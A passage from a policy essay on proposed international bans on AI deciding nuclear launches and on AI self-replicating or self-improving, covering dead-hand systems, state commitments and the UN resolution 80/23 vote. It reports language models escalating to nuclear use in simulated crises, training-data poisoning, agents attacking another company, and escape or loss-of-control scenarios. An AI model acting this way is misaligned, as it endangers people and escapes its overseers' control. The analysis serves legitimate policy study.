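A total ban could make the human decision worse by slowing warning and leaving the leader less time to think. AI Frontiers gives the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response as 15 to 30 minutes, and says that hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, cut it to less than ten. Suppose, using made-up confirmation times, that analysts need five minutes to confirm an attack and software needs two. In a 20-minute window, the leader would have 18 minutes to think with the software and 15 without it. In an eight-minute window, the leader would have six minutes with it and three without, so a total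 ban would halve the thinking time when there is least of it.

A state that obeyed a total ban while its rival cheated would also have the slower warning system. According to the race explanation, governments fear this kind of disadvantage, so the argument from low-cost prohibitions can't use the total ban as an example. It can only use the decision ban or, at most, a lenient human-control rule. The Global Call's nuclear example goes further than the decision ban and may be too broad.

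### The case for an automated response

Some strategists think even the decision ban would give up a valuable deterrent. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, a 2019 article in War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were shortening the time a president had to respond to an attack. They proposed an AI-based system, with responses chosen in advance, that would detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct American forces. An enemy would then have less reason to hope that a fast strike could prevent retaliation.

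The proposal relies on the idea that a threat is more believable if nobody can call it off, and there is some evidence for this. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control. If so, a state that automated its response could gain an advantage over one that did not, and accepting the decision ban would mean giving up that possible advantage.

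The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in the mid-1980s. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the Soviet leadership would have activated it in a crisis. If the system then lost contact with leaders and its sensors registered nuclear explosions, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would have launched command rockets to fly across the country and transmit launch orders to surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version but did not build it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but outsiders can't be sure how it works now or whether it still needs the officers.

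If Perimeter does need people to launch, it leaves the decision to junior officers rather than to a machine, and the decision ban would not affect it. McGuire nevertheless counts Russia as the one country with an automated decision system. He thinks Moscow has it because it does not trust its people to carry out the order, not because it sees a great strategic advantage. The United States has more confidence in its crews and would gain much less from such a system. The ban could therefore take little away from Washington but still take something away from Moscow. This difference matters for a treaty among all the nuclear powers, but less for the race between the United States and China.

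Geography may matter even more. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues quote an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. They think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI to speed up its response.

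The same episode is also a good argument for the ban. Pakistan did not launch, and the missile was conventional. A machine instructed to retaliate against any missile that might be nuclear could have turned a conventional war into a nuclear one.

States could give up more under the decision ban if AI makes submarines easier to find. States that keep missiles at sea can wait before launching, because an attacker can't destroy those missiles in a first strike. McGuire is "profoundly worried" that submarines will be much harder to hide within five to ten years, while Vaddi does not think the danger is close. If McGuire is right, governments may feel more pressure to launch quickly, and an automatic response might look more attractive.

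### Why governments might keep the decision anyway

In 1983 a partially automated Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles when there were none. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An automated system acting on the same data might have treated the warning as real.

Even a very reliable system could give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose it gives a false alarm once in 300 years on average, and a real nuclear attack happens once in 3,000 years. There would be ten false alarms for every true one, so launching whenever the alarm sounded would be a mistake ten times out of eleven. A system like Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions, should be much less likely to give a false alarm, but a system meant to respond before an attack lands cannot wait for that evidence.

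An enemy could also deceive the system. Su and colleagues describe how someone could skew an AI system's output by corrupting its training data, and how the system's opacity makes the error hard to spot. AI Frontiers argues that an AI system trusted with nuclear decisions would have to be extremely resistant to such manipulation, and that this resistance has proved very hard to achieve. A third country might even use such manipulation to try to start a war between two others.

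Engineers could not train an AI launch system on real examples, because there have been few nuclear crises and no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. They would have to rely on simulations, or on language models trained on what people have written about nuclear war, and they could not check beforehand whether the system would behave sensibly in a real war.

Leaders also have selfish reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves, and according to AI Frontiers, authoritarian rulers will probably be even less willing than elected ones to give it up. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's leader, can order a launch. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves some room for him to change his mind.

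Lowther and McGiffin's idea had little support in the Pentagon. Shanahan, still head of its AI centre, publicly rejected it in September 2019 and said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated to use AI. Luke O'Brien replied in War on the Rocks that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". A government can also prepare for a strike on its leadership in other ways, such as spreading its command posts, letting other people give the launch order if the leader dies, and keeping some weapons where an enemy can't reach them. The decision ban allows all of these.

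The automated response therefore has some deterrent value in theory, but it also creates a risk of accidental nuclear war that its owner would share. The United States and China seem to give up very little by accepting the decision ban. Russia and Pakistan probably give up little too, though this is less certain.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, tested how the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. The two countries were fictional but loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The story gave the models an explicit deadline in twelve games and none in the other nine.

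In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The models moved simultaneously. They picked from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war, and saw only verbal descriptions of them, with no numbers for severity. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents.

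At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it to full war. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a test without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was.

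Some accounts have exaggerated these results. AI Frontiers writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but 95% is the share of games with at least one nuclear use, and each game gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. It also endorses a headline that calls the models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, although Payne's games had no human players.

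The design probably also raised the numbers. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. One scenario told a model that its opportunity might not come again, and the model cited this as a reason to press on. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that newer models may behave differently. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that the games were all in English, and some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

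A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gives much lower figures. It tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios, posed as multiple-choice questions with real countries as the decision-makers. Each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers.

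The gap between 1.9% and 95% is smaller than it looks. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the models, the scoring and one side's escalation provoking the other.

Jensen and colleagues also asked the models every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. This inconsistency may be a better reason than any escalation rate to keep such models away from launch decisions, because a government could not be sure what its own system would do.

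These experiments suggest that a state would gain little from giving a language model this authority, which makes the decision ban look like even less of a sacrifice. But Payne says that no one proposes giving a model this authority. He and Jensen's team are more concerned about models that advise the people who decide, which the decision ban does not restrict.

### What the decision ban leaves in place

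Imagine one program reports incoming missiles with high confidence, and a second offers the president three ways to respond, none of which is to wait. The president has six minutes and picks one. The missiles turn out not to exist, but nobody has broken the ban, because a human made the decision.

Many experts consider a human in the loop necessary but not enough. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the principle "woefully insufficient". Daryl Kimball, who runs the association, worries that commanders under pressure will choose from options generated by a machine that leave out more creative solutions. People under stress are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over their own judgment.

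Shanahan is especially concerned about AI outside the nuclear system. An analyst might use a language model for a routine intelligence assessment, which goes into a broader assessment that informs nuclear planning. By the time the information reaches the president, perhaps nobody remembers that AI was involved. Small errors could also grow as they pass from one AI system to the next. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The decision ban does not require this disclosure, and a human-control rule would help only if it applied well beyond the nuclear system.

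Not everyone is so worried. AI Frontiers argues that leaders will not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment, and Vaddi thinks scholars may have focused too much on the danger of enemies planting false information. Better software could also catch false alarms that people would miss. But leaders' trust in their own judgment only protects them from bad advice, because a president who can reject a recommended target still can't personally check whether missiles are coming.

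Hardly any government plans to let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, so states would give up little by banning it, but the ban would also leave a lot of risk in place. Shanahan calls automated launch authority "relatively easy to proscribe", yet he considers a formal agreement unlikely in the near term.

Measures that would do more to reduce the remaining risk would also require more of governments. Kimball's list includes automatic barriers against AI-enabled escalation, regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. He says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to these same systems to gain what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage". If these governments refuse such limits, fear of falling behind would be a much more plausible explanation than it is for the lack of a decision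 ban.

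## What nuclear-armed states have agreed and refused

If a ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons would require little of the United States and China, the argument from low-cost bans still depends on their having rejected it. They have not quite done so. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in varying terms, that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and the United States and China have said so jointly. The text that all nine declined to support, a General Assembly resolution in late 2025, covered much more than the decision to launch.

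### The promises, word by word

How much these promises cover depends on small differences in wording. Most of the wordings appear in the Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

The plainest version came from an advisory body, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended in January 2021 that key states affirm a policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". This policy is roughly the same as the decision ban.

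In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised more. Britain's defence AI strategy, published in June, said the country would keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. Two months later, in a joint paper submitted to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all three countries promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. This human-control rule covers the warning before the decision and the order after it, as well as the decision itself. The American policy of October 2022 repeated the rule and applied it to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start.

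China had no part in any of this. In September 2024, many governments at a summit on military AI in Seoul endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that described human control over the same critical actions as "especially crucial". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not.

Two months later Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only the decision and omits the blueprint's phrase about informing and executing. So in the same autumn China did not endorse the human-control rule but accepted the decision ban. This suggests that the breadth of a text matters to Beijing, although the comparison is imperfect because the blueprint covered much more than nuclear weapons. China may have disliked some other part of it, or preferred to deal with Washington alone.

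The Biden–Xi sentence is a weak promise. The two leaders affirmed a need but did not quite commit to meeting it, and the sentence neither defines control nor includes a way to check compliance.

Congress wrote another version into section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. This protects a different step, the role of the people who carry out the order. It is written on the basis that the president decides, and it does not cover the information he uses to decide. A president can't drop this policy by changing a strategy document, as he could with the 2022 promise.

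The other nuclear-armed states have mostly made unilateral statements. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan has told the United Nations that it supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and wants every nuclear-weapon state to endorse the principle. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that people must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. Taken literally, this is broader than the sentence Xi agreed with Biden, but the passage doesn't single out nuclear weapons.

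Russia's wording is the loosest. Russia said in its report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, under strict oversight by the country's top leaders. A decisive role could mean much less than control over every launch. Perimeter, the Soviet system that leaders would switch on in a crisis and leave to a few duty officers, might well fit that wording.

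In its own report to the same conference, the Trump administration said that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. Trump thus upheld Biden's commitment to human control, although no treaty required it. He did so through a statement of American policy rather than a renewed promise to China.

| Date | Who | What people are to control | Version | Form |
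|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Human-control rule | Joint political commitment |
| September 2024 | Seoul endorsers, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan | The same | Human-control rule | Political declaration |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Decision ban | Joint statement |
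| Defence act for 2025 | US Congress | Execution of the president's decisions | Part of the human-control rule | National law |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Decision ban | National policy |
| 2026 | Russia | People have a "decisive role" | Unclear | National policy |
| May 2026 | United States | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Human-control rule | National policy |

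The Arms Control Association calls all this a "broad but loose consensus". It lists no statement by Israel or North Korea. It also found no agreed definitions, and no active talks among the main nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

The consensus is loosely worded. Suppose an automated system prepares to retaliate and gives the president 60 seconds to cancel. He is "on the loop" rather than in it, because he can only stop an attack that the machine would otherwise carry out. American and Chinese officials could disagree about whether he also has "human control over the decision", and the 2024 sentence would not settle it.

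### Mexico's resolution

Mexico began consultations on the subject in July 2025 and presented a draft on 30 October to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored it, and Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland were among the states that joined later (United Nations library record, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*). Mexico's delegate told the committee that the draft would need no money and would set up no new mechanism or process (United Nations transcript, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

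The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as resolution 80/23. It has four operative paragraphs, which are the ones that ask for something or decide something:

1. The Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI, until the world has eliminated the weapons.
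2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI-enabled command systems will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to report on these policies voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security".
3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament bodies.
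4. It puts the subject on the agenda for the 2026 session.

The resolution includes the decision ban, but the ban takes up only half a sentence in the second paragraph. All the surrounding text concerns whole command systems, so a government voting on the resolution as a whole could not support the ban without also supporting the provisions on those systems.

Of the rules people propose for AI in nuclear command and control, the resolution is closest to the human-control rule, which Britain, France and the United States had already promised to follow. It does not keep AI out altogether. The three governments promised human control over *critical actions*, whereas the Assembly demanded it over *systems*. Under the promise, a government can let a minor program sort radar data unsupervised, because it can say that the program does nothing critical. That would be harder to argue under the resolution.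 The resolution's request for published doctrine was also new.

The resolution went only modestly further than the policies of Britain, France and the United States. It was a much bigger step for China, which until then had accepted human control over the decision and nothing else.

In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the Biden–Xi sentence and called on others to make similar declarations. It also took note of the human-control rule but credited it only to France and Britain, although the United States had signed the same paper. The preamble's only passage on the benefits of AI is about disarmament, where AI might help with verification and transparency. It does not suggest that AI could catch a false alarm or give a leader more time to think.

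### The vote

On 31 October the committee adopted the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, so none voted in favour.

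Split votes were common in the committee, which took recorded votes on 49 of the 63 texts it adopted that session. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, describe this particular split as the familiar divide between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

The divide was much less sharp than usual, though. On the same day, the Assembly voted 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether. Almost the same number of states voted for Mexico's text, but only a fifth as many voted against it. At least 36 of the 45 states that opposed the treaty resolution did not vote against Mexico's. Australia supported Mexico's text and Japan abstained, and both rely on American nuclear protection. So not every state that depends on nuclear deterrence can have seen Mexico's text as an attack on it.

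The Assembly also passed a resolution that day on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5. It set up informal talks in Geneva. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed it, together with Burundi. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained.

This fits poorly with the race explanation. Military AI includes targeting, drones, logistics and intelligence, where an army might well hope for an advantage over its rivals. Nuclear command is a small part of it, and governments say they want people in charge there anyway. If fear of falling behind had driven the voting, France and Britain should have been warier of the general text, but they were warier of the nuclear one. However, the general text committed them to very little beyond further discussion, and the talks it set up were to cover both "opportunities and challenges", so perhaps they simply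 found it easier to accept.

### The reasons governments gave

Britain, France and the United States explained their position jointly in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a speech that covers nine texts and has three sentences on Mexico's resolution. The three governments say that they could not support the resolution and complain that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. They then repeat their commitment to human control over all the actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision, which restates most of the resolution's content.

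Their objection can be read in two ways. Mennesson and Harjani take it to be about the benefits of AI for nuclear command systems, though the speech itself mentions only AI applications. On their reading, the three governments wanted to protect something they expect to use, such as faster warning. The race explanation could then apply after all, because a state that slowed its own warning systems would worry about rivals that did not. On the other reading, the governments found the text one-sided and would have voted for a more balanced one.

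Countries without nuclear weapons made the same complaint, which is some evidence that it was more than an excuse. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Australia and Switzerland voted in favour but wished the text had included more on how AI could reduce nuclear risk. Japan and Australia may have been sympathetic to their ally, the United States, but Switzerland is not a US ally.

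India gave the clearest account of its objection. Its delegate told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, which amounted to publicly accepting a ban on AI making that decision. But he also said that AI in nuclear command was very complex, that states lacked a common understanding of the main concepts, and that AI might improve nuclear command systems. India abstained because it did not want to stigmatise a whole technology.

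Russia objected to almost everything in the initiative except the idea of human control. According to the United Nations transcript of the 30 October meeting, the Russian delegate thought it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider question of strategic stability. He said discussions should take place mainly among nuclear-armed states because the subject is extremely sensitive. He also called the initiative "clearly premature" because states had not agreed what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be open to very different interpretations. He urged other delegations to join Russia in voting against it.

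The complaint about definitions matches what Russia had already told the United Nations, that international agreements should not use phrases with no clear legal meaning, such as "meaningful human control". The complaint is also convenient, because a government can keep calling a subject premature as long as it declines to discuss the definitions.

There is less direct evidence of China's reasons. Mennesson and Harjani write that its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, but Russia and the Western governments gave different reasons, so China's own remain largely unclear. China may also have disliked the request to publish doctrine. When it explained its vote on a Japanese resolution at the same 30 October meeting, it objected to uniform standards of nuclear transparency and said that each country should decide what to disclose.

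According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan objected that the resolution was too narrow because it left out risks that AI creates outside command systems. Pakistan also thought the sponsors had overlooked how much nuclear states differ in how they run their command systems and in what they tell the public about them.

### Was rivalry behind the votes?

Russia, India and the three Western governments all explained their votes on this text without mentioning a fear of falling behind. Their silence proves little, since governments seldom admit to such a fear in a disarmament debate. But others suspected it, including Iran, which voted in favour and said it was concerned that certain states put technological advantage ahead of collective security.

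The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American votes against both resolutions to President Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI. Its main evidence is the American speech on the general military AI resolution, which objected to a "global governance regime" for a critical technology. The United States did not raise this objection to the nuclear resolution, on which it joined the milder French statement. The race is a plausible explanation for the American votes, but it can't explain why France and Britain opposed the nuclear resolution, since they accepted the general one.

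Nuclear-armed states did show rivalry in these discussions, but over nuclear arsenals rather than AI. In the joint speech, France complained about an "opaque build-up" by one nuclear-weapon state, which it did not name. Three days later, the American delegate told the committee that disarmament was stuck because China and Russia would not engage in serious arms control, not because there were too few conferences, working groups or joint statements.

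A contest between the United States and China also does not easily explain the votes. Six nuclear-armed states with little in common, including Israel and North Korea, opposed the text. Three more abstained, including India and Pakistan, which had fought each other that May. If the two had been voting with their rivalry in mind, at least one might have seen an advantage in voting yes and leaving the other to justify its vote. The votes are easier to explain if these states share a dislike of having countries without nuclear weapons tell them how to run their arsenals.

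### Would a narrower text have done better?

Suppose Mexico had taken the half-sentence about autonomous decisions and submitted it alone. Some of the objections would have fallen away.

| Objection | Who raised it | Would it apply to the decision ban alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits of AI are missing | United States, Britain, France, India | Hardly, since AI could still help with warning and advice |
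| Key terms have no agreed meaning | Russia, India | Less, though states would still have to say what counts as a decision |
| Nuclear-armed states should discuss it first, as part of strategic stability | Russia | Yes |
| States differ in what they disclose | Pakistan | No, if the text did not ask for published policies |
| Risks outside command systems are missing | Pakistan | Yes, even more |

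Going by this table, India and the three Western governments might have voted for the short version. China had accepted nearly the same words in 2024. Russia would probably have voted against it anyway. This is guesswork, since governments don't always vote according to the reasons they give.

Egypt's account suggests the opposite. According to the United Nations transcript of the 3 November meeting, its delegate said that the sponsors had given up a considerable part of the draft's ambition in search of agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still "elected to turn their back". Mexico's concessions did not win the vote of any nuclear-armed state.

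That should lower confidence that better drafting was all it needed. But Mexico, whatever it cut, kept the demand about whole command systems and put it first, so this isn't a test of the narrow ban. Zimbabwe's delegate came much closer to the narrow ban when he explained his country's vote by saying that AI should never be in a position to make decisions related to a launch.

### The United Nations and the summits in 2026

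Resolution 80/23 brought the subject back to the Assembly's agenda in autumn 2026, which guaranteed a debate but didn't oblige states to agree on anything. India repeated in the October debate that humans should make the decision.

The committee adopted Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. The resolution wasn't about AI, but the vote shows how little these four nuclear powers were inclined to follow the majority.

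Meanwhile, after Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement a day later used a different name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

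The channel and the dialogue are procedures and include no promise about nuclear launch. They could still matter, because the Arms Control Association had found in July that nobody was discussing how to put human control into practice. American and Chinese officials could now use them to work out what their 2024 sentence means.

In late 2026 Scott Bessent, the Trump administration's Treasury secretary, said that both leaders want humans involved in major military action and that this had "nothing to do with competition". His remark suggests that he sees human control as separate from the race, which the argument from low-cost prohibitions also assumes.

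However, his report is weak evidence of an agreement, because it is one side's spoken account and there is no written text to compare it with. "Major military action" covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed, since an officer who watches a screen while a system picks its targets would count as involved. The 2024 sentence is still the firmer commitment on paper.

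If, as the remark suggests, neither leader sees human control as a competitive matter, simple rivalry can't explain why they didn't put it in writing. They may not have thought it worth the trouble, or one of them may have wanted something in return.

### How much of the ban states have agreed

The United States and China made a political commitment to the decision ban in a joint statement. India has adopted it as national policy, and Pakistan supports it in principle. Britain and France are also committed to it, because they have promised human control over every critical action, which includes the decision. Russia's wording is too vague to count it as a seventh state with any confidence, and Israel and North Korea have apparently said nothing.

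Even the six have made overlapping promises rather than a single agreement. Three nuclear-armed states signed the 2022 joint paper. At least four endorsed the Seoul blueprint, but China did not. China has joined only one of the texts, with one other state. Pakistan would have no way to know whether India means the same thing by human control as it does, and none of the promises is binding under international law.

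Step 3 of the argument, that states have not agreed to the ban in binding form, is therefore true for the nuclear case. But the vote on resolution 80/23 does not prove that nuclear powers rejected a ban that would have required them to give up almost nothing. They rejected a non-binding resolution containing a broader and more demanding rule, so the vote doesn't show whether they would accept a treaty containing only the decision ban.

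The vote can't simply be counted as evidence for the race explanation either. A supporter could say that governments accepted the less demanding version and refused the more demanding one, as the race explanation predicts. This argument fits China fairly well but fits Britain, France and the United States badly, because the resolution would have required so little of those three beyond what they had already promised, and they repeated that promise while refusing the resolution.

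## The proposed ban on autonomous self-replication

The ban on AI-initiated nuclear launch came to a vote, though only as half a sentence in a longer text. No government appears to have proposed a ban on autonomous self-replication to other governments, although scientists and campaigners have written several versions since 2024. These versions differ considerably in what they forbid, and therefore in what a state would give up by accepting them.

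### Ability, tendency and act

The best-known version comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on a red line against AI that is "able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. The red line covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

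The proposed ban covers both self-replication and self-improvement, which are quite different. A system that copies itself produces another system no better than the original, while one that improves itself becomes more capable. Hardly any developer wants a system to copy itself without permission, but several are working hard on something close to self-improvement.

The word "able" also matters. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) divides self-replication into capability (whether a system can succeed if it tries) and propensity (whether it tries). A ban could target either, or only the act. Human law mostly targets acts, so burglary is illegal but locksmiths may learn to open locks.

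Read literally, the Beijing red line and the example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* both forbid the ability to self-replicate autonomously. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* has a narrower rule that forbids only the act, under which AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, contributed to that article and signed the Global Call, so the difference in wording may not reflect a disagreement.

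The Beijing scientists may not have meant to outlaw the skill either. Whether a system can copy itself depends partly on where it runs. A model without access to its own weights can't copy them, however skilled it is at moving files, so a developer could perhaps comply through good security. The statement also puts the burden on developers to show that their systems "will not" cross the red lines, which sounds more like a rule about acts than about skills. A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, adds that developers should show this to domestic authorities.

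None of these texts makes clear whose approval counts. A criminal who steals a model and tells it to spread has given explicit human approval. The Beijing wording might still prohibit this if the model did all the work, because it requires human assistance as well as approval, whereas the Global Call's wording requires only authorisation.

Researchers who test for self-replication use still other definitions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a Chinese technical report, requires an agent to put a complete working replica of itself on other machines "without human supervision". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the system must earn money, acquire computing power and adapt when someone tries to stop it, so a system could easily meet the first definition and still fall far short of the second.

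### What each version would cost

The least demanding version of the ban, which could be called an escape ban, would forbid any AI system from setting up a running copy of itself beyond the control of the people responsible for it.

A ban on autonomous self-replication would not stop developers from doing anything they want to do. A company's model weights are among its most valuable secrets, and a competitor could obtain an escaped copy. The copy would earn the company nothing, and the company might be held responsible for any damage the copy causes. The company's government seems to have no reason to want an escape either.

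The one possible exception is a military, which might want a cyber weapon that carries a capable model through an enemy's network without contact with its base. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists deliberate human decisions to release highly autonomous systems among the ways people could lose control of AI. But a commander who released such a weapon would have approved its copying, so the Global Call's wording would probably allow it. States therefore give up little by accepting the ban, but it leaves out one of the more worrying cases.

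Although nobody wants a model to escape, preventing it takes money and time. Developers have to isolate their test environments, watch what their agents do and sometimes stop work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The World Economic Forum's contributors think a useful red line should be demanding in this way and require much more than filters on a model's output. If only one country enforced such a rule, its companies would lose some time to foreign competitors. This disadvantage is small compared with giving up a technology, but the race explanation could still apply.

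Banning the ability to self-replicate would cost developers far more than banning the act, because customers pay for the skills involved. To copy itself to another computer, a model has to find files, move them, install software and fix whatever goes wrong. A developer can train a model to refuse a request to copy itself, but the model still has these skills. The developer could instead block the model's access to its own weights, but not after publishing them for anyone to download. A strict ban on the ability would therefore most affect companies that release open-weight models.

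A ban on all copying would also affect agents that start other agents. An agent with a large job may split it among several helpers that run on the same model, and developers want this because it saves time. Some participants in The Future Society's London session wanted to go further and keep advanced models away from large financial and cloud computing services. This would make escape harder, but it would also stop an agent from renting a server for a customer who asked for one.

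The self-improvement half of the Beijing red line would require AI companies to give up the most, because they are openly automating their own research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made that rating. That same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

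None of this clearly breaks the Beijing rule yet. Ya Libnan's *When the creators of Artificial Intelligence ask for time* (2026) notes that people at Anthropic still direct and review the work, and that OpenAI denies that fully autonomous self-improvement is happening. The rule would start to restrict companies when human approval became a formality, or when they wanted to do without it. A laboratory that had to keep a person involved in every step might then fall behind one that did not.

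Researchers disagree about whether such a limit is workable. Those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines for automated research. One thought that making a red line more concrete makes it less relevant to the danger that prompted it. Another feared that setting limits too early could hinder beneficial work. Even supporters saw problems, including that almost any software that makes other software run better could count as self-improvement.

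Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was discussing self-improving systems when he said that even worried developers "fear slowing down because competitors" could forge ahead. He counted countries among those competitors. On self-replication, nobody seems to argue that a country would fall behind if its models did not escape.

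The Beijing text is therefore a poor example of a low-cost ban. If a government rejected it, outsiders could not tell whether it objected to the limit on self-replication or the costlier limit on self-improvement. Campaigners have since emphasised self-improvement more. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published during the General Assembly in September, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, where each AI system helps to build a better one. Four days later, Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) made a similar demand for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Two of the three groups behind the first statement also run the Global Call.

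### Four borderline cases

A treaty would have to deal with a lot of routine copying, and the proposed wordings do not always give an obvious answer.

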